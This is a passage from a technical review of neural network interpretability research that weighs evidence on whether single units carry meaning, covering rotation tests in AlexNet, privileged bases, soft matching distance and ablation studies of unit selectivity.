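Fong and Vedaldi compared single units with combinations in AlexNet, using a version trained on ImageNet. For each Broden concept, they looked for the unit that best marked the concept's pixels, much as in Network Dissection. They then trained a weighted combination of all the units in the layer to do the same job. If *on*ₖ is 1 where unit *k* exceeds its usual threshold and 0 elsewhere, the combination marks a pixel wherever

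Σ *w*ₖ × *on*ₖ > 0

This task covered the 682 concepts with pixel labels. A second task covered 1,189 concepts. For this one, the researchers averaged each unit's activation over the whole image and trained a classifier on these averages to predict whether the image contained the concept. They scored both tasks on images not used for training.

On average, combinations did better than single units on both tasks. The percentage of concepts for which the combination was at least as good as the best unit varied by layer:

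| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Telling whether it is in the picture | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a single unit is a special case of a combination, so a combination with enough training data should rarely do worse. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few examples or very small objects. The size of the improvement is better evidence. Across several networks, combinations did two to four times as well as single units when the network had learned from human labels, and five to six times as well when it had not. Bau and colleagues had found few object units in networks trained without labels, and the larger improvement in these networks suggests that they represent many of the same concepts in a more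 distributed way.

Even that comparison may overstate the advantage of combinations in the pixel task, because a single unit's mask is too small to cover much of a large object, whereas a combination can join the masks of many units. The classification task has no such limit, and combinations did better there too. But the researchers trained the weights used in both tasks. The results show that a simple weighted sum can extract the information from the layer, but they don't show that the network extracts it that way.

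Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each unit served. In the first layer, about 15% of the units were the best single unit for 20 or more concepts in the pixel task. Some sharing was inevitable because there were 682 concepts and only 64 units, an average of 10.7 concepts per unit. But in most layers, a substantial fraction of the units were not the best for any concept. Unit 66 in the last convolutional layer seemed to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so people can interpret it even though it does not stand for any one of those animals.

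The trained weights also provide some evidence for the overlap that the generalisation argument depends on. Fong and Vedaldi compared the weights for different concepts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the pixel task, the concepts closest to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). Adding and subtracting concepts gave less convincing results. For example, "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was closest to "sky", but with a similarity of only 0.17.

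### Structure in whole vectors

Adding patterns together can lose information about how the parts are arranged. If the code for "cats chase dogs" were just the sum of its three word patterns, "dogs chase cats" would have the same code. Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that a network could avoid this by combining each part with its role before adding the patterns.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks have codes of this kind. They approximated a network's *vector*, the full list of activations at one point, with the formula

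vector ≈ *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *f*ᵢ is a list of numbers for a part, such as "cats", and *r*ᵢ is a list for its role, such as the subject of the sentence. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. *W* and *b* turn the sum of these products into a vector of the same length as the network's own. The researchers fitted all these numbers to the network's vectors, replaced those vectors with the approximations, and checked whether the output was still correct.

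For small networks that reversed lists of letters, McCoy and colleagues defined each letter's role as its position counted from both ends. With these roles, the outputs were correct at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network. A version that ignored the order of the letters did poorly. They also replaced the vectors for the input in GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI, while it worked on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, and its behaviour remained largely unchanged. By editing the vectors to change the role of "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they made a network behave as if the lawyer were the clever one.

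This is stronger evidence than Net2Vec's that a network uses the code, because the network's own later layers had to work with the replacements. It is less direct evidence about single units, because the formula fits whether or not they are readable. In the simplest version, each number in the vector stands for one letter, which people can easily read. A different *W* spreads the same structure across the numbers, and none of them needs to be readable. The experiments show that a layer can have precise structure that researchers can edit without first finding a meaning for any single unit. The researchers have to propose the roles themselves, so a good fit does not prove that they found the simplest description.

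### A few units per concept

The two sides have found fairly similar numbers of units. Bau and colleagues had to ablate 20 of the 512 units in a layer (about 4%) to remove about half of the trees from generated pictures. In Net2Vec, performance at marking objects peaked with 16 of the 256 units in an AlexNet layer (about 6%). *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still includes a version of Net2Vec with 16 units per concept as a comparison. Some concepts needed more units. Marking colours took 128, and most types of concept needed up to 50 in the classification task.

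Földiák argues that such a sparse code combines most of the advantages of the two extremes:

| | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of things it can represent | Very low | High | Very high |
| Generalisation | None | Good | Good |
| Interference | None | Controlled | Strong |
| Tolerance of damage | None | High | Very high |
| Things it can represent at once | Unlimited | Several | One |

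Quian Quiroga and others described the celebrity neurons in similar terms in *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008). Spanne and Jörntell (2015) criticise this compromise in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*. They argue that sparse codes generalise less well than their supporters suggest, and that the experimental evidence for them is questionable. The first objection follows from the onion example, because when fewer units represent each animal, its pattern can overlap less with the patterns of similar animals.

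A sparse code, which represents each concept with a few units, supports the single-unit view only if those units have meanings of their own. Földiák points out that a code could assign each thing a few units at random, or it could use units that each represent a meaningful property, such as having stripes or four legs. Both codes could be equally sparse, but only in the second would it make sense to ask what a single unit means. Földiák thought that recordings from the visual cortex favoured the second kind. For an artificial network, the number of units that a concept needs is not enough to show whether each unit has its own meaning.

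## Whether single units are special directions

To find out whether a single unit has a meaning of its own, we need to compare it with other directions in the layer's activation space. If random combinations of units looked as meaningful as single units, finding a unit that responds to trees would be evidence about the layer as a whole, but not about single units.

### Random directions that look meaningful

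In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued that random combinations of units look as meaningful as single units. Researchers usually interpreted a unit by looking at the pictures that activated it most. If φ(*x*) is the list of a layer's activations for picture *x*, and *e*ᵢ is the direction of unit *i*, these are the pictures with the largest ⟨φ(*x*), *e*ᵢ⟩, which is the activation of unit *i*. Szegedy and colleagues replaced *e*ᵢ with a random direction *v* and looked for the pictures with the largest weighted sum of activations, ⟨φ(*x*), *v*⟩.

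They began with a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The digits that most activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, while those furthest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They then did the same with AlexNet, using photographs outside its training data. Again, the pictures for random directions seemed as closely related as the pictures for units. They concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole, and doubted that networks sort different factors into different units.

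The conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports. Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows of pictures by eye and gave no score. If a layer puts similar pictures close together, the pictures at the far end of almost any direction will tend to resemble one another. They also noted that this kind of analysis does not explain how a network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

A made-up layer with one bed unit and one tree unit shows how a direction can look meaningful without matching a concept. Direction A is 0.6 × bed + 0.8 × tree, and direction B is 0.6 × tree − 0.8 × bed:

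| Photograph | Bed unit | Tree unit | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Street with a few trees | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Car park | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom with trees outside | 10 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Bedroom | 10 | 0 | 6 | −8 |

A and B are the two original axes turned through the same angle, about 53 degrees. The rotation loses no information, because the bed unit's activation is always 0.6A − 0.8B and the tree unit's is always 0.8A + 0.6B. Any cut-off between 0 and 5 on the tree unit separates the three photographs with trees from the other two, but no cut-off on A or B does. On B, the bedroom with trees outside scores below the car park, although the forest and the street score highest and someone who saw only those two photographs would call B a tree direction.

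### Rotating AlexNet

Bau and colleagues ran this comparison on the 256 units of the last convolutional layer (conv5) in an AlexNet trained on images of places. They considered two possible explanations for readable units. One is that most directions in the layer match some concept, so units match concepts only because they are directions like any others. Rotating the layer would then change which concepts appeared but not how many. The other is that matches are unusual and training lines concepts up with the units, in which case a rotation would reduce the number of concepts that appeared.

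The researchers filled a 256 by 256 table with random numbers from a normal distribution, then adjusted its columns to be perpendicular to one another and have length 1. The resulting random orthogonal matrix, *Q*, rotates the space without changing any length or angle. If *f*(*x*) is the list of 256 activations at a location, *Qf*(*x*) is the rotated list. Each number in the rotated list is a weighted sum of all 256 activations. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size, and one unit rarely dominates.

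Bau and colleagues then applied Network Dissection to the 256 new directions as if they were units. They counted *unique detectors*, meaning the different concepts that matched at least one direction, so five tree detectors would count once. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. The researchers also tried smaller rotations, using fractional powers *Q*^α to move the axes along the shortest path from their original position (α = 0) to the full rotation (α = 1). The number of unique detectors fell as α grew.

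Bau's later thesis plots the same comparison with 72 concepts for the original units and 18 for a random basis, a drop of 75%. Object concepts fell from 32 to 5, but texture concepts fell only from 25 to 10. Random directions in this layer can therefore still detect some textures, while most of the object detectors depend on the original axes.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and the other on ImageNet, and the number of detectors fell in both. They also compared the best unit for a concept with the best rotated direction for it. The top pictures along one rotated direction consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the head unit, much like direction B in the table. This may explain why Szegedy and colleagues, who looked only at the top pictures, reached the opposite conclusion.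 IoU also depends on the heads that a direction misses and the other things it marks.

The rotation test shows that AlexNet's units match labelled concepts much better than random directions do, but not that they match better than every other direction. Fong and Vedaldi's trained combinations of units usually did better than the best single unit.

### The same answers from a rotated layer

The rotated layer is just as useful for classification as the original. Let *g* stand for all the later layers, so that the network's answer is *g*(*f*(*x*)). After the rotation, the later layers receive *r* = *Qf*(*x*) instead of *f*(*x*). Define a new set of later layers that begins by reversing the rotation:

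*g*′(*r*) = *g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*)

*Q*ᵀ is the transpose of *Q*, the same table with its rows and columns swapped. For an orthogonal matrix the transpose is also the inverse, so *Q*ᵀ*Q* changes nothing. Therefore

*g*′(*Qf*(*x*)) = *g*(*Q*ᵀ*Qf*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*))

The two networks give the same answer for every picture. In the made-up layer, a later calculation that used the tree unit would use 0.8A + 0.6B instead.

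Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn to use rotated activations without being given *Q*ᵀ. They took an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on places, froze it up to the pooling step after conv5, and retrained the last three layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. The first retrained layer takes weighted sums of all its inputs, so its weights can include the reverse rotation.

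Each side can use this result. Supporters of single units can point out that the axes AlexNet learned are special, since far more concept detectors lie along them than along a random set of axes. Their critics can reply that the network doesn't need those detectors to be accurate, because an equally accurate network exists without most of them. Bau and colleagues accept both points and conclude that researchers have to measure interpretability separately from accuracy. But they built the rotated network on purpose, so its existence doesn't mean that training would be likely to produce one.

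### Why training may favour the axes of units

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start from a network in which units could not be special. It has two layers and only takes weighted sums, so its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any rotation *O*,

*W*₂*W*₁*x* = (*W*₂*O*⁻¹)(*OW*₁)*x*

Rotating the first layer to *OW*₁ doesn't change the network's output as long as the second layer reverses the rotation. One unit in the first layer could therefore represent almost anything.

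Real networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, such as one that turns negative sums into zero, and this breaks the symmetry. In the table, the bedroom has the values 6 and −8 along A and B. If the network sets the −8 to zero before the next layer reverses the rotation, the bed signal becomes 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 and the tree signal becomes 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The photograph now seems to contain more tree than bed, and the next layer cannot recover the lost value from A and B. On the original axes, the same function would leave the bedroom's values of 10 and 0 unchanged.

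Brown and colleagues tested whether retraining could make up for such a rotation. They trained a small convolutional network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then rotated the first layer's sums before the nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, and repeated this for each layer in turn. The later layers could not undo the rotations. Accuracy fell substantially, especially for deeper layers, and the drop was similar to that with random weights in the frozen layers. AlexNet had withstood rotation because Zhou and colleagues rotated its activations after the nonlinear function, just before a step that takes weighted sums.

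The nonlinear function explains why some axes work better than others, but not why the better ones should match concepts such as beds or trees. Robinson (2025) also describes the function as a predominant constraint on whether neurons specialise, and connects it to the energy that a population needs to produce and transmit its patterns. This energy requirement may favour units that are inactive for most inputs, but that would not settle whether those units also match concepts that people have words for. Bau and colleagues could determine this for AlexNet only by measuring it.

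The argument also doesn't apply where a network has no function that acts on each unit separately. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Later layers take weighted sums of these numbers, so rotating the stream can leave the network's output largely unchanged if the weights that write to it and read from it change to match. There is therefore no obvious reason for the stream's individual numbers to be special, unlike the neurons inside the layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

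The evidence on the residual stream is mixed. Brown and colleagues cite work by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah in which transformers learned to use a stream with no preferred axes. They also cite evidence from Tim Dettmers and others that some unusually large features in language models line up with the stream's axes. Something other than a function applied to each number must explain this alignment.

### Whether networks share their axes

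If units are special because of the task and the nonlinear function, we might expect networks trained separately on the same task to develop similar units. Most measures of similarity between networks cannot detect whether individual units match. The Procrustes distance, a common measure, rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. By this measure, the layer with a bed unit and a tree unit would be identical to a layer whose units were A and B.

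Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure that allows researchers to reorder the units but not to rotate them. They show the same inputs to both networks and calculate the correlation between every unit in one and every unit in the other. The score is then

*s* = max Σ *P*ᵢⱼ × correlation(*i*, *j*)

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the share of the match given to unit *i* in the first network and unit *j* in the second, and the maximum is over all ways of dividing up the shares. Every unit in a network must receive the same total share, which allows comparisons between networks of different sizes and stops a very wide layer from seeming similar to everything. For two networks of equal size, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching. In the table, matching the bed unit with A and the tree unit with B gives correlations of 0.57 and 0.69, so the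 score is about 0.63. The score would be 1 if the second network had the same two units as the first in a different order.

Using this measure, Khosla and Williams found that the responses of individual units agree more than expected by chance, even in deep layers of artificial networks and in brains. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent axes between individual brains, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense, such as vision. It also reports that these axes require fewer active neurons, reduce the wiring to later stages, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. The interests that make faces or food important to people cannot be the only reason for the shared axes, because the artificial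 networks had none of those interests.

Brown and colleagues found much less agreement. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights and looked for the best one-to-one matching of their units. The correlations between matched units stayed far from 1, and making the networks up to 32 times as wide hardly changed them. For all but the narrowest networks, trained pairs matched less well than pairs with random weights, which suggests that training had made the units less alike.

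When Brown and colleagues gave two networks the same first two blocks of layers and froze them, the units in the networks' later layers matched each other much better. The choice of axes in deeper layers seems to depend partly on what the early layers happened to learn.

Both findings can be true, because agreement can be better than chance and still far from complete. Together they suggest that a network's units are special for that network, though other sets could work too. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper, goes further and argues that the constraints of a sufficiently hard task force networks that perform well to converge, down to their individual units. If so, the disagreement between Brown's networks might shrink on tasks harder than sorting small photographs into ten categories.

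Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the axes affect performance. They trained 180 classifiers on CIFAR-10, rewarding some for matching the units of a reference network and others for differing from them. At every layer tested, the networks trained to match were more accurate, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. The researchers see this as support for the idea that good axes help a network cope with its nonlinear functions. But the soft matching score also falls when two layers differ in more than rotation, so a network trained to lower the score may have ended up with worse information, not just the same information on worse axes.

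### Units against learned directions

Units do better than random directions, but researchers can also search for good directions. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 560 people for three online experiments comparing units with learned directions. They chose 80 units from 43 layers of ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

For each unit, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most and put the whole layer's activations for those pictures into a table *A*, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit. They then looked for two smaller tables with no negative numbers such that

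*A* ≈ *ZD*ᵀ

*D* contains ten directions, and *Z* records how strongly each one is present in each picture. Because neither *D* nor *Z* can contain negative values, the directions can only add to one another, which tends to separate a mixture into parts. The researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 pictures. If a unit responded to two unrelated things, this direction would ideally capture just one of them.

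Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit or direction, nine that activated it weakly, and two new pictures. They chose which new picture belonged with the strong group, so guessing would be right half the time. In the second experiment, the researchers tried to draw both groups from similar categories, because a participant could otherwise rule out a picture of a monkey without working out what the strong group had in common. The third experiment added synthetic images made to show what activates the unit or direction.

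| Correct choices | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Photographs from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Photographs and synthetic images | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The advantage of learned directions was statistically significant in all three experiments and grew with depth. It was largest in the second experiment, though not significantly larger than in the first. The units were still fairly readable, since people chose correctly about three times out of four. Removing a learned direction also lowered the network's score for a picture more than removing a unit did, except in the earliest group of layers.

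Colin and colleagues call their task only a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can group pictures correctly without being able to explain what the pictures share. The strong group also came from the 150 pictures with the highest activations, so the task has the same limitation as the rows of pictures in Szegedy and colleagues' study. A direction could do well even if it missed most other examples of the concept, as the rotated head direction did in AlexNet.

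The experiments favour learned directions over units, but they included no random directions for comparison. They therefore don't support a stronger suggestion Colin and colleagues make in passing, that interpreting units may be no more meaningful than interpreting arbitrary directions. In AlexNet, at least, most object detectors disappear when the representation is rotated, which is good evidence against that suggestion.

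## Whether interpretable units matter more to performance

Single units are a good place to start looking for concepts, since rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer destroys most of its object detectors, but this doesn't show that the network depends more on its interpretable units than on the rest. In 2018, a DeepMind team tested this by removing units from trained networks and found that highly selective units were no more important than the others. Much of the dispute since then has been about how to measure importance.

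### Removing units from three networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, studied three image classifiers: a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They ablated units in the first network and whole channels in the other two, and measured how much worse each network did.

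The value chosen for an ablated unit can affect the result. If the unit almost never produces that value, later layers may go wrong because the input is unusual rather than because they lack the unit's information. In CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero from then on. One possible reason is that many units are inactive for most pictures, which makes zero an ordinary value and the average an unusual one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes always using the replacement that does the least damage among those that carry no information about the input, because any extra damage comes from the replacement itself.

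Morcos and colleagues first compared networks that had learned something general with networks that had memorised their training pictures. They shuffled some of the training labels, so that a network could get those pictures right only by memorising them. They then removed units in random order and measured accuracy on the training pictures as more units were removed. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on true ones. Adding random noise to all the units at once gave the same result, so the difference is not specific to the directions of single units. The researchers suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a unit picked at random is more likely to be doing something necessary.

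The pattern also held when no labels were shuffled. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five most accurate on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five least accurate. In another set of 192 networks, robustness to the removal of units had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. Networks that generalise well seem to rely less on any single unit, whether or not that unit is interpretable.

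### Selectivity for a class

To find out whether readable units matter more than others, Morcos and colleagues needed a score for readability. They adapted one from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

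They ablated each unit in turn and compared its selectivity with the resulting rise in the network's loss, an error score that also depends on the network's confidence. On MNIST the rank correlation was 0.095, so removing more selective units tended to do very slightly more damage, though removing many of the highly selective ones did almost none. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers produced nearly all of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units was also no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

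The team got similar results with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class and counts information about several classes. They also found that batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, made units less selective and networks more robust to the removal of units. They concluded that a network may not need highly selective units to perform well, and that such units might even be harmful.

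Class selectivity, however, does not measure how well a unit matches a concept. In a made-up classifier for ten kinds of place, a unit that detects beds perfectly might have an average activation of 6 for bedrooms, hotel rooms, youth hostels and dormitories and 0 for the other six. The nine classes apart from bedrooms average 18 / 9 = 2, so the unit's selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that is active only for bedrooms scores 1, even if nobody can tell why it responds to them. The score also depends on the number of classes. With 365 kinds of place, a bed unit that still responded to only those four would have a selectivity of 0.98.

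The formula also ignores how active a unit is. A unit with an average activation of 0.01 for one class and 0 for the rest scores 1, although setting it to zero would usually have almost no effect.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledged the first of these limits, writing that they had not measured selectivity for features and that it was unclear whether their results would extend to it. In a DeepMind post for the public, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) made the bolder claim that interpretable "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones. The experiments support this if "interpretable" means active for a single class, as it does in the post. They did not test units like the one for hats, which match something that belongs to no single class.

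There is some evidence that units selective for features do matter more to accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe experiments by Ukita in which removing units tuned to edges at a particular angle hurt accuracy more than removing units without such a preference. But an edge at a particular angle is much simpler than a bed, so this shows only that some kinds of selectivity can predict a unit's importance.

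### What the average hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that most of what a unit does not show up in overall accuracy. Their main example is a unit that responds to beds, in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

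Every class had the same number of test pictures, so overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. The two losses add up to 38 points, which lowers the average across 365 classes by 0.10 points, about half of the overall drop. Other units were just as specialised. Removing one that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

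Averaging across classes is a good explanation for networks with hundreds of classes, but a weaker one for networks with ten. If a unit is active for only one class, setting it to zero can reduce accuracy on that class alone. With 365 classes, this can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. On CIFAR-10 or MNIST, it could lower it by about 10 points, which would be easy to notice. Averaging is therefore unlikely to explain why so many selective units in those two networks had little effect on accuracy when set to zero.

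Zhou and colleagues scored each unit by the largest drop in accuracy for any class when the unit was ablated, which also creates a statistical problem. The largest of 365 noisy numbers will almost always be positive, even if the unit does nothing useful. Suppose that ablating a unit only tips borderline answers, and that of the 200 test pictures in each class, an average of four go from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The average drop is zero, but the largest of the 365 drops would typically be about 4 points. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and only 50 test pictures in each, the same rate of tipping would typically produce a largest drop of about 10 points. Chance can't explain the 23-point drop for youth hostels or the grouping of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs, but it could explain a good part of the smaller drops.

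We can check this by comparing the largest drop from removing a unit with the largest drop from removing a random direction. Zhou and colleagues removed random directions by rotating the layer at random, setting one of the new coordinates to zero and reversing the rotation. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, another image classifier, the drop for the worst-hit class was smaller for random directions than for units. The control isn't perfect, because removing a unit may change more of the network's answers than removing a random direction does, and that alone would raise the largest drop. The comparison is still much better evidence than the size of the drops alone.

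These results don't yet show that removing interpretable units does more damage than removing others. When Zhou and colleagues compared all the units in AlexNet, they confirmed the earlier finding that removing units with higher class selectivity does less damage to overall accuracy, and the same was true of units that matched a concept better. For the worst-hit class, removing either kind of unit did more damage, but concept alignment, measured by IoU, predicted this damage less well than class selectivity did. The researchers suggest that a unit matching a concept contributes to many classes, as we'd expect of a bed unit, since beds appear in several kinds of place.

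Concept alignment did about as well as class selectivity at a different task, predicting which class a unit matters to most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets and tested it on the 512 units in the last convolutional layers of two others. Using the units' scores for every concept, it named the right class for 198 units (38.67%). Using their selectivity for every class, it named the right class for 195. Guessing would get one or two right if all classes were equally likely. The concepts a unit matches therefore help considerably in predicting which class its removal will hurt most.

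Barrett and colleagues, whose review shares two authors with the original study, were not persuaded. They called the relationship between class selectivity and damage to the worst-hit class significant but relatively weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude, which explains about 5% of the variation in the units' ranks. They accepted that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, but pointed out that many others were unimportant.

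A selective unit can also help one class at the expense of the rest. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) deleted units one at a time from AlexNet and a related network, VGG-19. In one late layer of AlexNet, selectivity correlated at −0.43 with the rise in loss, meaning that deleting more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Deleting some selective units even lowered the overall loss. Among 597 such units, deletion typically made the network worse at the unit's preferred category and slightly better at the other 999. The harm to the preferred category is the more informative result, because the units were chosen for lowering the overall loss when deleted, so some improvement elsewhere was expected. When the researchers kept only 1,000 units of a layer, a mixture of more and less selective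 units did better than either kind alone.

Similar specialisation appears outside vision. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that in a general-purpose audio model, switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected recognition of those genres more than switching off random neurons did.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

Removing one unit often has little effect, so it makes sense to remove several that serve the same class. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference.

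In their 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues also tested whether the important units are enough by themselves. For each of 365 kinds of place, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on that class. They ranked the units on training pictures and measured the effect of removing sets of them on different pictures, so that units that ranked high by chance could not inflate the result. They scored the network on telling each class apart from all the others, with both sides counting equally, so a network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50% on ski resorts.

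| Units removed | Ski resorts against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. After the top 20 were removed, the network could hardly recognise a ski resort but did nearly as well as before on everything else. When only those 20 were kept, it could still pick out ski resorts but was almost useless for other places. The results were similar on average across all 365 classes, where removing a class's top 20 units lowered its score to 53.0% and removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

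So a small part of the layer carries most of what the network needs to recognise a given place, which fits a sparse code much better than a dense one. This result doesn't show that all 20 units are interpretable, because Bau and colleagues chose them by how much removing them reduced accuracy, not by whether they matched a concept.

To see how a unit's importance relates to its interpretability, they counted the classes for which each unit was among the four most important. With 365 classes and 512 units, the average was just under three. Units that were important to many classes tended to match concepts better than units that were important to one class or none.

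This is the most direct evidence that concept-matching units matter more, and it helps explain the earlier results. Snow, trees and beds are useful for recognising several kinds of place. A unit that detects one of them is not especially selective for any single class, so a test of class selectivity can miss it. Removing it also doesn't have to do more damage to any one class than removing other units does. The evidence is still a correlation in one layer of one network, and being useful to many classes is not quite the same as having a large effect on overall accuracy.

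### Copies and combinations

Redundancy is a more basic problem for every experiment that removes one unit at a time. If another unit carries the same information, the removed unit can look unimportant even if the network needs that information.

Networks do seem to store copies of the same information. Dropout, a training method, switches off random units at each step. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network could withstand this by copying the same information to several directions, but only as many times as the dropout rate required. Consistent with this, networks that had memorised shuffled labels withstood the removal of units up to roughly the fraction that dropout had switched off in training, and then got worse quickly. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also attributes a network's robustness to several units representing the same features. In that study,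 some units mattered to most classes, others to particular classes, and some not at all.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, used cumulative ablation. They ranked units by a score, removed them one by one from the bottom or the top, and compared the damage to performance with that from removing units in random order. If a score reflects importance, removing low-scoring units first should do less damage than random removal, and removing high-scoring units first should do more.

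They recorded only whether each unit was on or off, and their two main scores were mutual information with the class and a version of selectivity. This version measures how far a unit's behaviour on one class departs from its behaviour overall, for the class where this difference is largest. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for exactly one of them scores 3.3 bits for selectivity but only 0.47 bits for mutual information. A unit that is on for exactly five scores 1 bit on both.

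Across whole networks, the results looked much like those of Morcos and colleagues. In a digit classifier trained with dropout, removing the units with the least information about the class did far *more* damage than removing units at random. When Amjad and colleagues worked through each layer separately, the relationship was usually the other way round, and the informative and selective units were the important ones. Four made-up units show how both can be true:

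| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early | 0.1 | 6 |
| 2 | Early | 0.2 | 8 |
| 3 | Late | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | Late | 0.8 | 3 |

Within each layer, removing the more selective unit harms performance more, but across the network, removing the two most selective units harms it least. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises because early units are general-purpose and all later units depend on their output, while later units are more selective but often have copies. Amjad and colleagues concluded that comparing such scores across layers is a mistake. The same warning applies to the AlexNet correlations that Zhou and colleagues reported, because they pooled all the network's units.

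But the paradox can't fully explain the original findings. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation layer by layer, it was still negative in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network, though absent in the later ones. Kanda and colleagues found their negative correlation within a single layer. Amjad and colleagues studied only fully connected networks, which have no convolutional layers, and the relationship was weak in those trained with batch normalisation. The convolutional networks in the original study had also used batch normalisation.

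Cumulative ablation also shows how much layers can differ. In one CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of the 250 units in the third hidden layer were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, and removing all the others made almost no difference. In the fourth layer, the network failed completely only after about 250 of the 500 units were removed, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. The 70 units in the third layer would look important by almost any measure, but many in the fourth would look dispensable if they were removed one at a time.

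How active a unit is also matters. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, sorted the units in each layer of four ImageNet classifiers into 16 groups by selectivity and average activation, then removed one group at a time. They measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. Selectivity alone predicted the damage poorly, but removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage in all four networks. Removing that group from one layer of AlexNet lowered the bookcase class by nearly 300 places. This supports the suspicion that some units with a high selectivity score are too weakly active to matter.

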